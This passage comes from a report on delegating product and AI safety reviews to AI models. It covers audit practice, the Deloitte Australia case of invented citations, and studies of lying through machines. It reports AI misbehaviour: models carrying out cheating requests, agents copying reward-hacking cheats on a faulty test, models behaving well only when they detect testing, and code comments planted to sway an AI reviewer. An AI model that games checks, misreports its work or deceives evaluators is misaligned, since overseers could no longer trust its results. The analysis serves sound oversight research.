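This second arrangement is a form of routing, and an invented example shows its weakness. Suppose a company has 1,000 contracts, 50 of them recorded wrongly, and the AI gives high scores to 100 contracts, including 40 of the 50. Auditors test those 100 and find 40 errors, so the tool appears to work very well, but their results don't reveal the other ten errors. The FRC tells auditors to stay alert for signs that the remaining contracts are riskier than expected, but they would have to infer this from the contracts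 the AI selected.

The contract example is safer than it may sound because the firm can test the same revenue with other procedures. A product reviewer who relies on an AI's score may have no other check.

US research offers some evidence in favour of AI. *Is artificial intelligence improving the audit process* studied 36 large US audit firms from 2010 to 2019, using employees' CVs to estimate each firm's investment in AI. A fairly large increase in investment (one standard deviation) was associated with a 5% lower likelihood that a client would later have to correct its published accounts, known as a restatement. However, firms that hired AI specialists may also have been improving in other ways, and restatements don't include errors that nobody finds. The study period also ended before audit firms had today's language models.

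There is less evidence on those newer systems. In *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, a proposal hosted by the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, Holmstrom and Peters predict that generative AI will make auditors less motivated and so worsen their judgement. They describe two experiments to test this, but the proposal has no results.

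### Audits fail without AI too

Auditors weren't necessarily doing well before AI. In the fraud experiment, 46% of the auditors who had supposedly developed the test themselves didn't pursue the warning it gave them, and this was the better-performing group.

Inspections of real audits also find serious problems. Ciferi, an accounting blog, reports that the FRC inspected 14 audits by BDO, one of the six largest UK firms, and judged that seven needed no more than limited improvements and four needed significant ones. The sample is small, BDO did worse than its peers, and a bad audit doesn't prove that the accounts were wrong. Still, anyone who wants to show that an AI has made audits worse has to compare its work with audits like these.

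### The Deloitte report in Australia

A well-documented case of people missing an AI's errors comes from an assurance review, which is similar to an audit. In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte to give independent advice on whether the computer system behind its Targeted Compliance Framework was working as intended. The framework penalises jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025, and DEWR published it on its website.

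On 22 August, a journalist contacted DEWR about a welfare academic's concerns with the report. According to the correspondence released by DEWR (2025), the report cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who had confirmed that neither existed. It cited one of them on five pages. It also cited a journal article that seemed not to exist, and gave the wrong title for a real one. Fortune (2025) identified the academic as Chris Rudge of Sydney University, and reported that the errors included an invented quotation from a court judgment.

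DEWR had agreed that Deloitte could use a language model to analyse computer code. But in a letter to Australia's finance department, Deloitte (2025) explained that its team had also used AI for two publishing tasks after finishing the review. The team used it to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations, for which they gave it their full list of sources. Formatting footnotes sounds like a low-risk job, which may be why nobody checked the result carefully enough.

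Deloitte's staff had received training in the limits of AI, including the need to check its output against the sources. According to the letter, people reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. In October, Deloitte's chief executive gave a different account in a letter of apology to DEWR, accepting that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). Both accounts could be true if the check was hasty. Which is closer to the truth matters because a company can enforce a check that people skipped, but needs to redesign one that they carried out and that still failed.

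DEWR asked Deloitte to return the final instalment of its fee, A$97,587.11, and Deloitte agreed to a partial refund. Deloitte told the finance department that it had informed DEWR of the cause of the errors, but DEWR replied that nobody had told it the cause was AI.

Deloitte maintained that the errors didn't affect its findings or recommendations, and sent a corrected report in September after a review under its chief risk officer. DEWR replaced that version in February 2026 to make further corrections, according to its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025). The department doesn't say what was corrected or whether AI had caused the errors. In November, Fortune (2025) reported a similar case involving a Deloitte report for a government in Canada.

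These were among the easiest AI errors to catch, since anyone who searched for the books would have found that they didn't exist. They came to light because DEWR had published the report and an expert in the field happened to read it. Companies rarely publish their product risk reviews, so outsiders rarely get the chance to find errors in them.

### Three habits worth borrowing

Audit has long had to deal with the risk of trusting other people's work, and three of its practices apply to machines as well.

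Auditors use the term professional scepticism for keeping a questioning mind and assessing evidence critically. A sceptical auditor who reads that a customer owes $2 million looks for evidence that the debt isn't real. In Peters's study, putting auditors in a frame of mind to argue against what they read reduced their excessive trust in the tool. The FRC suggests that auditors might also identify risks themselves and compare their list with the AI's, which gives them a way to notice what the AI left out.

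Auditors can also be too sceptical of good advice, as they sometimes were in the Dutch experiments. Stirnkorb, one of the researchers behind those experiments, told Moone that auditors learn "to be skeptical about everything they do". This scepticism helps the client when an auditor doubts an AI's objection more than the client's explanation. In a product review, the claim that a launch is safe needs the most doubt, whether it comes from an AI or the product team.

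Re-performance is more demanding. The auditor independently repeats some of somebody else's work and compares the results. To check a company's interest calculations, for example, an auditor might pick 30 loans and work out the interest from the original contracts. A company could do the same with an AI reviewer by having experts assess some launches from the original material, without seeing the AI's conclusions.

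This limits blind reliance because it produces an answer that doesn't depend on the machine. It works even on people who aren't sceptical, since they can't copy an answer they haven't seen. But the sample has to include cases the AI approved. If the auditors in the FRC's contract example also re-examined some low-scoring contracts, they would have a chance of finding the ten errors the AI missed, although they might need a very large sample when errors are rare.

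The third practice is to make a named partner responsible for the whole audit, including work by junior staff, outside specialists and software. In the UK this person is called the Responsible Individual, and the FRC said when it released its guidance that AI does not change who is accountable. Legal responsibility for a product launch is a separate question, but the practice also gives someone a personal reason to check the work. A partner whose reputation and licence are at stake has much more to lose from a missed problem than most product reviewers do, and can't blame the tool.

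But a partner can't repeat a whole team's work and mostly sees summaries of it. Deloitte had a lead partner on its work for the Australian government, and the work it delivered still cited invented books. Making a partner responsible helps only if the partner makes sure somebody has looked up the sources in the footnotes.

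## What goes wrong when the team under review supplies the evidence?

A product reviewer works largely from the team's own account and usually can't check it independently, whereas anyone who doubted Deloitte's footnotes could search for the cited books. If the team leaves something out, a careful reviewer can reason well and still approve a harmful launch.

### One wrong answer

Suppose a team builds a feature that suggests new contacts to an app's users. One component, which another team wrote, ranks the suggestions partly by which phones have used the same wi-fi network. Two patients at the same addiction clinic may therefore see each other's names. Under a questionnaire process like the one on Meta's slide, the review might go as follows:

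1. The form asks whether the feature uses location data. The team answers no, because it never asks for anyone's GPS position. Nothing in its answers mentions wi-fi.
2. The system works out a risk level from the answers. With no location data, the feature counts as low-risk.
3. Low-risk projects get an automatic decision, so no expert opens this one.
4. The system lists the requirements for a low-risk feature. The list leaves out the ones for location data, such as asking users' permission.
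5. The team confirms that it has met every requirement on the list, which is true.

If the team under review leaves a crucial fact off the form at step 1, nobody gets another chance to notice it. An auditor who later compares the decision with the form will find that they match.

The safeguards in this process all rely on the same answer from the team under review. Suppose an AI reviewer, an expert and a final compliance check each miss 20% of harmful launches, independently of one another. All three would miss 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, of harmful launches. Now suppose the three safeguards rely only on the team's form, and the form doesn't mention the harm in 5% of harmful launches. They would miss all of those launches and 0.8% of the rest, or nearly 5.8% in total. Even a perfect AI reviewer would only reduce that to 5%.

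The team might give the wrong answer because it doesn't know about the wi-fi ranking. Or it might know, and write that the feature "uses contextual signals to improve relevance", which is true but won't make many readers think of location. Or it might know that the answer is yes and tick no. The approval looks the same in each case, but clearer guidance won't stop a team from lying, and the threat of punishment won't help if the team doesn't know what its product does.

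### Honest mistakes

App stores provide the best evidence on honest mistakes. Since 2020, Apple has asked developers what data their apps collect and published the answers as privacy labels. Google has done the same since 2022. Researchers can compare the labels with what the apps actually do.

The privacy labels are often wrong. *Lalaine* (2022) tested 5,102 iPhone and iPad apps and detected 3,423 cases of non-compliance. *AVP-Inspect* (2026) examined 50 apps for Apple's Vision Pro headset by hand and captured data traffic from 31 of them. Of those 31, 15 sent types of data missing from at least one of their privacy disclosures.

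Much of this looks more like confusion than deceit. *Disclosure Divergence* (2026) cites a study of Google's labels that found over-reporting as well as under-reporting, and a developer who wants an app to look harmless has no reason to say it collects data it doesn't. *PrivPRISM* (2026) cites a comparison of more than 100,000 apps in which 60% had inconsistent labels in the two stores, though some of those apps may behave differently on different phones. For *The Overview of Privacy Labels and their Compatibility with Privacy Policies* (2023), researchers emailed 30,000 developers and got 889 usable replies. The developers who replied were often unsure how to fill in the form, or whether to count data that other companies' code collected, and they were probably more conscientious than average.

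In *Matcha* (Li, Cranor and colleagues, 2024), 12 Android developers created privacy labels for their own apps, using both Google's form and a tool that scans the code and asks the developer to confirm or reject what it finds. The tool made the labels more accurate for 11 of the 12. It corrected errors caused by forgetting, misreading the task, misunderstanding the code, and not knowing what third-party components collected. But in early tests, some developers were so confident that they rejected correct suggestions. A scan also can't show what happens to data after it leaves the phone, so the developer still has to supply some of the answers.

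Unlike most app developers, a large company has privacy specialists to help with its forms. But its products also contain more code that the team filling in the form didn't write, such as the wi-fi ranking.

### Wording that wins approval

A test at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, closely resembled a questionnaire review. Authors there complete a checklist of 15 questions about their paper and justify each answer. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes a GPT-4-based assistant, offered to these authors, that read the paper and judged whether each answer needed improvement. Only the authors received its scores, which did not affect acceptance.

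The researchers then tested whether authors could game the assistant. They had another model, GPT-4o, rewrite the justifications over three rounds using the assistant's feedback, without changing the papers. Across 234 papers, scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. Some of the new justifications were false. GPT-4o invented details of the hardware behind one experiment and made up a web address for some code, and the assistant accepted such answers. The assistant couldn't open links, but it had the paper's text and could have detected that the hardware details were missing from it. A current model might well do better.

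Real authors also revised their answers. In 40 cases they submitted a paper twice, usually with longer justifications the second time. Some of these revisions were probably improvements, since 35 authors described specific changes they would make because of the feedback. Others may have responded to false alarms, since 14 of the 52 authors who reported problems said the assistant was too strict. A company therefore can't just ban resubmission. But a team clarifying a badly written answer looks much like one searching for wording that will pass. Product teams have a motive to search for such wording if their evaluations depend partly on launching quickly, as Krieger said Meta's do.

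### Lying to a machine, or through one

A team can lie to an AI reviewer by deliberately ticking the wrong box on a form. It may also be lying through another AI if it tells that AI to fill in the form and get the project approved.

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, Nature, 2025) reports thirteen experiments on the second kind of lie. Participants saw ten die rolls and received one US cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by exaggerating. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others instructed a machine to do it. The first experiment had 597 participants. The second had 801 and made delegation optional, with very similar results.

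| Who reported the rolls | Share of people who were honest |
|---|---|
| The person | About 95% |
| A machine, following the person's exact rule for each roll | About 75% |
| A machine, trained on examples the person chose | About 50% |
| A machine, with a dial the person set between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

People were less honest when they could get a false report without spelling out the lie. The study's dial may exaggerate this effect because only one of its seven settings counted as honest, so a random setting would be honest just 14% of the time. However, Köbis and colleagues got similar results when they changed the dial's labels.

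About a quarter of people who wrote instructions in ordinary language asked for some cheating. In the die-roll task, they asked for no more of it from machines than from human agents. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of requests to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models carried out about 95% of such requests in the die-roll task and 60% in a tax evasion task. The most effective safeguard was a line at the end of the person's instructions explicitly forbidding the models to misreport, but it usually didn't stop all the cheating. All four models are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often.

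These percentages shouldn't be applied to employees. The participants were Americans recruited online, who could earn at most 60 cents from the die rolls and faced no penalty for lying. An employee who lies on a risk form could lose their job and get somebody hurt, but also stands to gain far more than 60 cents from a successful launch. The experiments also had no colleagues or managers, who could push an employee toward lying or toward honesty.

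The pattern seems more likely to carry over. A manager who tells an AI to "complete this assessment and keep us in the low-risk category" never has to state anything false. A junior employee given the same instruction might refuse, and the company loses that protection if an AI that follows the instruction completes the assessment instead.

In *Honesty in the Digital Age*, Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche (2018) tested whether people lie more to a machine than to a person. They had people toss a coin ten times at home and paid them about $2 for each win they reported. People misreported an estimated 7.6% of their losing tosses when they told a person over Skype, and 23.4% when they typed the results into an online form. In a second experiment, people who had already reported suspiciously many wins were more likely to choose the form over the call. If product teams decide when to ask for human review,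 the teams with something to hide may likewise be the least likely to ask. The setting is artificial, but Maréchal and colleagues cite evidence that such tasks predict real misconduct, including absence from work.

Liars in that experiment could not be caught, but in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (Protte and Mir Djawadi, 2025) they could. In this study, 170 students each drew a numbered card in private and reported the number, with a higher number meaning a larger prize. A person or a computer might then check the winner's card and cut the prize. When students knew the rules for checking, 12.5% told the biggest possible lie to a person and 9.7% to a computer, a difference that could easily be chance. When the rules were secret, the figures were 20.9% and 47.4%. Each group had only about 40 students, so the size of this gap is uncertain. Still, a company that keeps its checking rules secret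 may encourage bigger lies, and if it publishes them, teams learn which answers to avoid.

### Why AI reviewers accept reassurance

A sceptical AI reviewer might still catch a false answer. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested how sceptical language models are when they look for security flaws in code. Each model received a piece of code along with notes from static analysis, which is software that examines code without running it. Some notes were true. Others falsely claimed that the code contained a safety check, for example that line 12 checked a number before the program used it, or falsely claimed that a check was missing. The models could have tested any of these claims by reading the code.

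The study ran 16,572 audits using 916 pairs of flawed and corrected functions (short sections of a program) and eleven model set-ups. The model deepseek-chat found 75% of the flaws when given true notes, but 64% when given false assurances about the same code. Liu and Gao then tested seven more models, and false assurances significantly reduced detection in four of them, by 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, and sometimes improved it because the model looked for the missing check and found it.

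The models could spot most false assurances but often didn't check them. During its audits, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it separately to check each claim against the code, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances.

They tried eight remedies on deepseek-chat:

| Remedy | Change in share of flaws found, when assurances were false |
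|---|---|
| Tell the model to quote the code before relying on a note | +11 points, but could be chance |
| Remove all assurances | No effect |
| Reword assurances as claims to verify | +18 points at first, then +7 on new code, which could be chance |
| Print the line of code beside the note that cites it | No effect |
| Have the model judge the code before it sees the notes | +5 points |
| Check claims in a separate step and remove the false ones | +6 points |
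| Check claims in a separate step and show which are false | +13 points at first, then +12 on new code |
| Judge first, then see the checked notes | +6 points |

Only the separate check that displayed the false claims still helped on new code, raising detection from 54% to 66%. With a second model, the gain was half as large and could have been due to chance. The gain from rewording did not carry over to new code, so companies that adjust their AI reviewer's instructions until it does well on a set of old cases may see the improvement disappear on new ones.

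The instructions told the models that the analysis was exact for the code they were given, so a product team's assurances might be less persuasive. All eleven set-ups also used Chinese models, and most ran without extended reasoning, so the leading American models might behave differently. More importantly, Liu and Gao's models had the code. If an AI reviewer has only a questionnaire, a separate check can find contradictions between the team's answers but can't detect a consistent lie, so the company needs evidence that doesn't come from the team.

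Submitted material can also contain text meant to sway an AI reviewer, such as a code comment claiming that a tool has found the code safe.

### Ten attempts at approval

Even an AI reviewer that wrongly approves a harmful proposal only 5% of the time is vulnerable to a team that keeps rewording and resubmitting it. If each version has an independent 5% chance of approval, the chance that at least one of ten passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Another AI could write the ten versions in a few minutes.

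Real attempts aren't independent, partly because the product stays the same. If the AI objects to something that no rewording can hide, it will probably object again. Suppose half of harmful proposals have no chance of approval and the other half have a 10% chance on each attempt. The average is still 5% per attempt, but the chance of approval within ten attempts falls to 33%.

But teams also learn from each rejection, which raises their chance of approval on the next attempt. If that chance starts at 5% and feedback adds two percentage points each time, it reaches 23% on the tenth attempt, and the chance that at least one of the ten attempts passes is 78%. In the NeurIPS test, three rounds of feedback raised most scores, which suggests that this kind of learning is realistic.

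A log of every draft, including those the team abandoned, would let the reviewer consider this history. On the tenth attempt, it could see the nine rejections, and perhaps that the team had changed its answer about location from yes to no without changing the code. The company could then let a rejection stand until the team changes the product or a person overturns the decision, so that rewording alone wouldn't get the team another AI review. The log would also show how often approvals follow a string of rejections.

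A team could get around the log by testing its wording on a different AI first or by submitting the feature as a new project, so the company would need to match projects by their code as well as their names. Logging could also discourage teams from asking about risks early if they fear a clumsy first draft will count against them.

Repeated submissions can wear down human reviewers too. Someone who has rejected a colleague's project four times, with the launch date approaching and a senior manager asking about the delay, may give in on the fifth attempt even if the wording hasn't changed. An AI reviewer doesn't get tired or worry about its career. But a person remembers earlier versions and can ask questions that aren't on the form. Each attempt with a human reviewer also requires a meeting, so few teams would try ten times.

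None of these studies tested human and AI reviewers against the same persistent team, so it isn't clear which would give in sooner. But the damage could spread further with an AI, because wording that fools it may work for every team in the company that hears about it, whereas a team that wears down one human reviewer gets one project through.

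## Can sample audits or a second AI catch what the first one misses?

A company that lets AI approve most launches has two fairly cheap ways to look for harmful ones the AI approved by mistake. People can audit a sample of the approvals, as Meta says it does, or a second AI can check all of them. An audit of a few hundred launches will probably expose an AI reviewer that fails often, but it will usually miss rare failures. A second AI catches more of the rare failures, though far fewer than its accuracy would lead you to expect, because language models tend to make mistakes on the same cases.

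### What an audit of 300 launches can find

Meta conducts tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year, according to Protti. Suppose a company automates 27,000 of its 30,000 annual reviews, and 0.1% of the automated decisions are seriously wrong. The AI would make 27 false approvals a year. Nobody at the company knows that number, and the audit is meant to provide a rough estimate.

If 27 of 27,000 assessments are unsound and experts review a random sample of 300 again, the chance that all 300 are sound is 0.999³⁰⁰, or 74%. The audit therefore has only about a 26% chance of including at least one unsound assessment.

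The experts may also fail to recognise a bad launch that they review. The form they work from may leave out the crucial fact, and people are more likely to miss faults that are rare (the low-prevalence effect). If the experts recognise half of the bad launches they review, the chance of finding at least one in a given year falls to about 14%.

An audit that finds no faults still puts a likely upper limit on the fault rate. If the true fault rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no faults in *n* random cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so after *n* clean cases one can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it works well for samples larger than about 30. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have not yet seen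 a disaster with a particular operation. After 100 trouble-free operations, the rule gives an upper limit of 3% on the risk.

By the same rule, 300 clean audits put the limit at 1%, or 270 false approvals. But if the experts recognise only half of the faults, 300 audits give only as much information as 150 perfect ones, and the limit rises to 2%, or 540. If 27 harmful launches were on the market, the company would probably still get a clean result, which couldn't rule out as many as 540.

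Larger audit samples catch more faults, but detection improves slowly as the sample grows. The figures below are based on the assumption that experts recognise half of the faults they encounter. A company could test this assumption by planting cases with known faults.

| Launches audited | Chance of finding at least one of the 27 | Average number found | False approvals a clean audit can't rule out |
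|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 14% | 0.15 | 540 |
| 1,000 | 40% | 0.5 | 160 |
| 3,000 | 79% | 1.5 | 54 |
| 6,000 | 96% | 3 | 27 |

Auditing 3,000 launches would double the experts' workload, since they already review the 3,000 that the company didn't automate, and it would find only one or two of the 27. Random audits are therefore a poor way to remove rare faults, but they are much better at detecting a general breakdown. If a change to the AI raised its rate of false approvals from 0.1% to 1%, even 300 audits would have a 78% chance of finding at least one.

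If the company finds one fault in its sample, there are almost certainly others among the launches it didn't check. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US standard on audit sampling, requires auditors to project what they find in a sample onto everything they sampled from. One fault in 300 projects to 90 in 27,000, or 180 if the experts recognise half. Both figures are far too high in this example, because a sample of 300 is too small to produce any estimate between zero and 90, including one near 27. But withdrawing the one bad launch and looking no further would be a worse mistake than overestimating the number of faults.

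### Aiming the audit

Under the PCAOB standard, auditors examine every item that is too important to sample, and they can sort the rest into groups of similar items and sample each group separately. A company could likewise have experts check every launch aimed at children, then sample the other launches by type.

Suppose 2,700 of the automated launches, a tenth of the total, involve health, location or teenagers, and that this group contains 18 of the 27 false approvals. If the experts draw all 300 audits from this group, their chance of finding at least one false approval rises from 14% to 64%. On average, they find one, nearly seven times as many as before, with the same amount of work.

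The other nine are among the 24,300 launches that nobody will audit, and a clean audit result gives no information about them. Some go unaudited because nobody recognised the danger. The contact-suggestion feature that ranked people by shared wi-fi would not be in the location group, because its team had answered that it used no location data. A company that chooses launches to audit based on past incidents can likewise miss any kind of harm it hasn't yet caused.

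This is a good reason to follow another of the standard's rules, that every item should have some chance of selection. But if the company uses 100 of its 300 audits on the 24,300 other launches, it has only about a 2% chance of finding one of the nine. Those 100 audits would be more likely to reveal an unexpected harm that was common. If it affected 3% of those launches, the chance would be 78%, provided that the experts still recognised half of the cases. They may well recognise fewer if nobody has thought of the harm before, especially if they work from a checklist.

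Some harmful launches may have no review to audit. The PCAOB standard points out that sampling a company's recorded items cannot reveal items it left out, so an auditor looking for unrecorded sales might start from shipping documents instead. Product safety auditors could likewise start from changes that reached users and check whether each one had a review. Experts could also trace complaints and injuries back to a launch, which would sometimes reveal a danger that no form mentioned.

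### How often two models miss the same thing

A second AI can read all 27,000 approvals, so it avoids the problem of small samples. Suppose it misses 5% of harmful launches. If its errors are independent of the first AI's, it will miss about one of the 27 harmful launches the first AI approved. If it repeats 60% of the first AI's misses, it will miss about 16.

A second AI reviewer might catch 95% of harmful launches overall and still miss most of these 27, because the first AI already missed them. Errors that two reviewers tend to make on the same cases are called correlated errors, and they can matter more than the second reviewer's overall accuracy.

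Nobody seems to have measured how often AI reviewers make the same mistakes in product risk reviews. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) comes closest, with a test in which GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the better of two chatbot answers. When one model was wrong, another was also wrong 64% of the time on a general set of questions and 72% of the time on a safety set. If the models' errors had been independent, those figures would have been about 8% and 29%.

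At those rates, a second AI would also miss 17 or 19 of the 27. Choosing between two answers is a different task from spotting a hazard, so the real share missed could be higher or lower, but 60% doesn't look pessimistic.

A better-known 60% figure comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% for random guessing. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. The 60% can't be used to estimate the share of misses that a second model would repeat, because a product review usually ends in approval or not, so two reviewers who both wrongly approve a launch always give the same answer. A more relevant finding is that accurate models shared more of their wrong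 answers, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that allows for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of cases by chance alone (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). For yes-or-no decisions, their measure of similarity reduces to

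(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the two models actually agree on 91% of cases, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.5. The second model then repeats 55% of the first one's errors, compared with 10% if the models were independent.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models by accuracy and compared each with models of similar ability from other developers. The more capable the models were, the more similar their mistakes. The reason is unclear. Some questions may be hard for every good model, but Hossain and colleagues found that difficulty explained only part of the overlap between leading models. The cause hardly matters to a company, because a launch that both reviewers find hard to judge still gets through.

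### Would a different vendor or a larger panel help?

Buying the second AI from another company seems to help only a little. In Hossain and colleagues' general set, errors had an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between Google's own models. (Zero would mean unrelated errors, and 1 would mean identical ones.) *Hidden Clones* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, found a larger difference, with 0.67 within model families and 0.53 across them, but 0.53 is still a lot of overlap.

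A weaker model may be more useful as a second reviewer than another leading model. The errors of leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small models that anyone can download. But the small models answered only 66% of the general questions correctly, compared with 92% for the three leading models. A panel that mixed both kinds did slightly worse than the three leading models on the general questions and slightly better on the safety set.

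Larger panels run into the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families questions such as whether one sentence follows from another. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of *r*, their votes carry about as much information as

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, that is 2.2 votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Even when the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9% of the time. The best single model did about as well as the whole panel or better on every set of questions, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

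Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, and many of the questions were ambiguous, so some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements. Better models are also now available. Still, he estimated that ten people from the same pool would provide four to six independent votes, about twice as many as the nine models. This is some reason to prefer a human as the second reviewer if a company can afford only one.

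A majority vote may also be the wrong way to use a panel of models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. That last figure is inflated, because when 15 models choose from a short list of answers, one will sometimes be right by luck. Instead of taking a vote, a company can send a launch to a person whenever any model objects, though this will cause more false alarms.

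Whether a second AI is worth having depends on how many harmless launches it flags. Suppose it flags 11 of the 27 harmful launches and 3% of the harmless ones. Experts would have about 820 launches to read, and one in 75 would be harmful, compared with one in 1,000 in a random audit. So even if the second AI repeats most of the first one's mistakes, it could help experts find 13 times as many harmful launches for the same amount of reading. If it flagged 20% of the harmless launches, the experts would have 5,400 to read and would find only about twice as many as in a random audit of the same size.

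Approval by both AIs is much less valuable. It would lower the chance that a launch is harmful from one in 1,000 to about one in 1,600. A manager who assumed that the two AIs' errors were independent would estimate the chance at about one in 19,000. The second AI is far more useful for choosing what people should review than for ruling out the need for human review.

A second AI also gives a poor estimate of the first one's accuracy. In the example, it would report at most 11 false approvals when there are 27. Kim and colleagues saw this in practice when models overstated the accuracy of weaker models they graded, because they accepted mistakes that both made. Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for those models' accuracy.

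To measure how often two AI reviewers make the same mistakes, a company needs a set of launches that the first reviewer got wrong. Kohli's estimates stabilized after about 200 questions, but his models were wrong about a third of the time. Two hundred automated approvals would include only 0.2 false ones on average, so the company would have to build its set from past launches that caused harm or write harmful proposals to test.

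The overlap may also depend on what the second AI reads. All of these studies gave every model the same material, but a second AI that reads the code as well as the product team's form might notice the wi-fi ranking.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Two AIs may make their mistakes separately, but AI systems that can see one another's work may also pick up bad habits from it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, counting each working session as one agent.

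The agents had to solve programming problems in which one visible test was faulty and failed every correct solution. They could submit honest code or report the fault. Their instructions forbade cheating, such as making the program print the wrong answer that the test expected. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record.

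Agents sometimes cheated without seeing an example. When Vaid told agents working alone that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. In teams that had an empty record and weren't told this, 4 of 68 agents cheated. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, and other OpenAI models showed the same pattern, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it could see an accepted cheat.

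One experiment added an AI reviewer that read the code, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But of the 172 agents that then saw one of these cheats in the record, 59 cheated too, even though the record nearly always marked the cheat as rejected.

Vaid didn't test whether AI reviewers on a panel corrupt each other. The agents that picked up the habit of cheating were writing code, and the reviewer, which was the same model, did its job almost perfectly. So a model that breaks a rule in its own work can still recognise the breach in another's. That is mildly encouraging for using a second AI, at least when the fault is visible in what it reads. Whether reviewers become more lenient after seeing each other's approvals remains untested, but a company can easily avoid the risk by hiding each model's verdict until all of them have answered.

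The findings bear more directly on the AI agents that product teams use to prepare their submissions. If those agents can look up approved proposals, and one got through by calling location data "contextual signals", they could copy that wording into hundreds of others without any person intending to deceive. This is a possibility to test, not a prediction, because programming problems with a faulty test differ greatly from risk forms.

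If agents do copy a falsely approved submission, an audit that finds the original may come too late to stop them. When Vaid added a note to the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the agent responsible, the share of agents that cheated fell from 96% to 68%. A company that overturns an approval should therefore also search for later submissions that resemble the original submission. It could also hide the original from the agents, although Vaid did not test whether this stops a cheat from spreading.

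## What changes when AI models help to review the safety of AI models?

Delegated review takes an unusual form for AI developers because the product is itself an AI and the reviewer is often an earlier version of it. Before a release, a developer tests whether the new model might help someone build a weapon, deceive its users, or ignore the limits on what it may do. Other models now run many of those tests and read most of the results.

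AI reviewers can find misbehaviour so rare that human readers would almost certainly miss it. But a reviewing model may be too lenient with related models or share their blind spots, and the model under review may behave well only because it has detected that it is being tested. People still decide whether to release the model, but they rely mostly on evidence from the developer's own tools.

### What the reviewing models do

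Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives a detailed account. It reports on the abilities and risks of Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards.

Much of the assessment relies on an automated audit of about 4,100 sessions. People wrote most of the roughly 2,100 scenario descriptions. An older model, Mythos 5, acts as the investigator. It plays the user, sets up tools for the new model, and can rewind a conversation to try another approach. Mythos 5 also judges each session, scoring it on several dozen measures, such as whether the new model deceived the user or acted without a required human approval.

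Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, screened training records for cheating. Anthropic's staff also used Mythos 5.1 extensively in their own research and engineering before its release, probably including on software for testing models. According to the system card, Mythos 5.1 often states guesses as facts, exaggerates how complete its work is, and fails to verify important claims, all of which would be serious faults in anyone who writes safety tests.

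Finally, Anthropic had Mythos 5 review a near-final draft of the system card's chapter on alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developer intends. Mythos 5 could read many of the company's internal messages, and Anthropic asked it to look for misrepresentations and missing concerns. Its review called the draft accurate and "unusually candid" but listed three omissions. The draft described only one of three incidents that staff had grouped together internally, left out a borderline test result, and listed only some of the audit's blind spots. Anthropic published the review with a reply saying that it considered the other two incidents less concerning and needed outside parties' approval to describe them, and that the test result was within the range expected by chance.

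This arrangement is better than giving an AI reviewer only a team's questionnaire, because Mythos 5 could compare the draft with a record that wasn't written for the review. However, it only spot-checked the figures, and outsiders can't see the messages it read.

Other developers disclose less about how they use models in reviews. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment test that the model had to pass before employees could use it, and monitoring of its full working records. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes tests on thousands of scenarios and automated monitoring of live traffic, but doesn't explain how much of the scoring is done by people.

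### Who decides on a release

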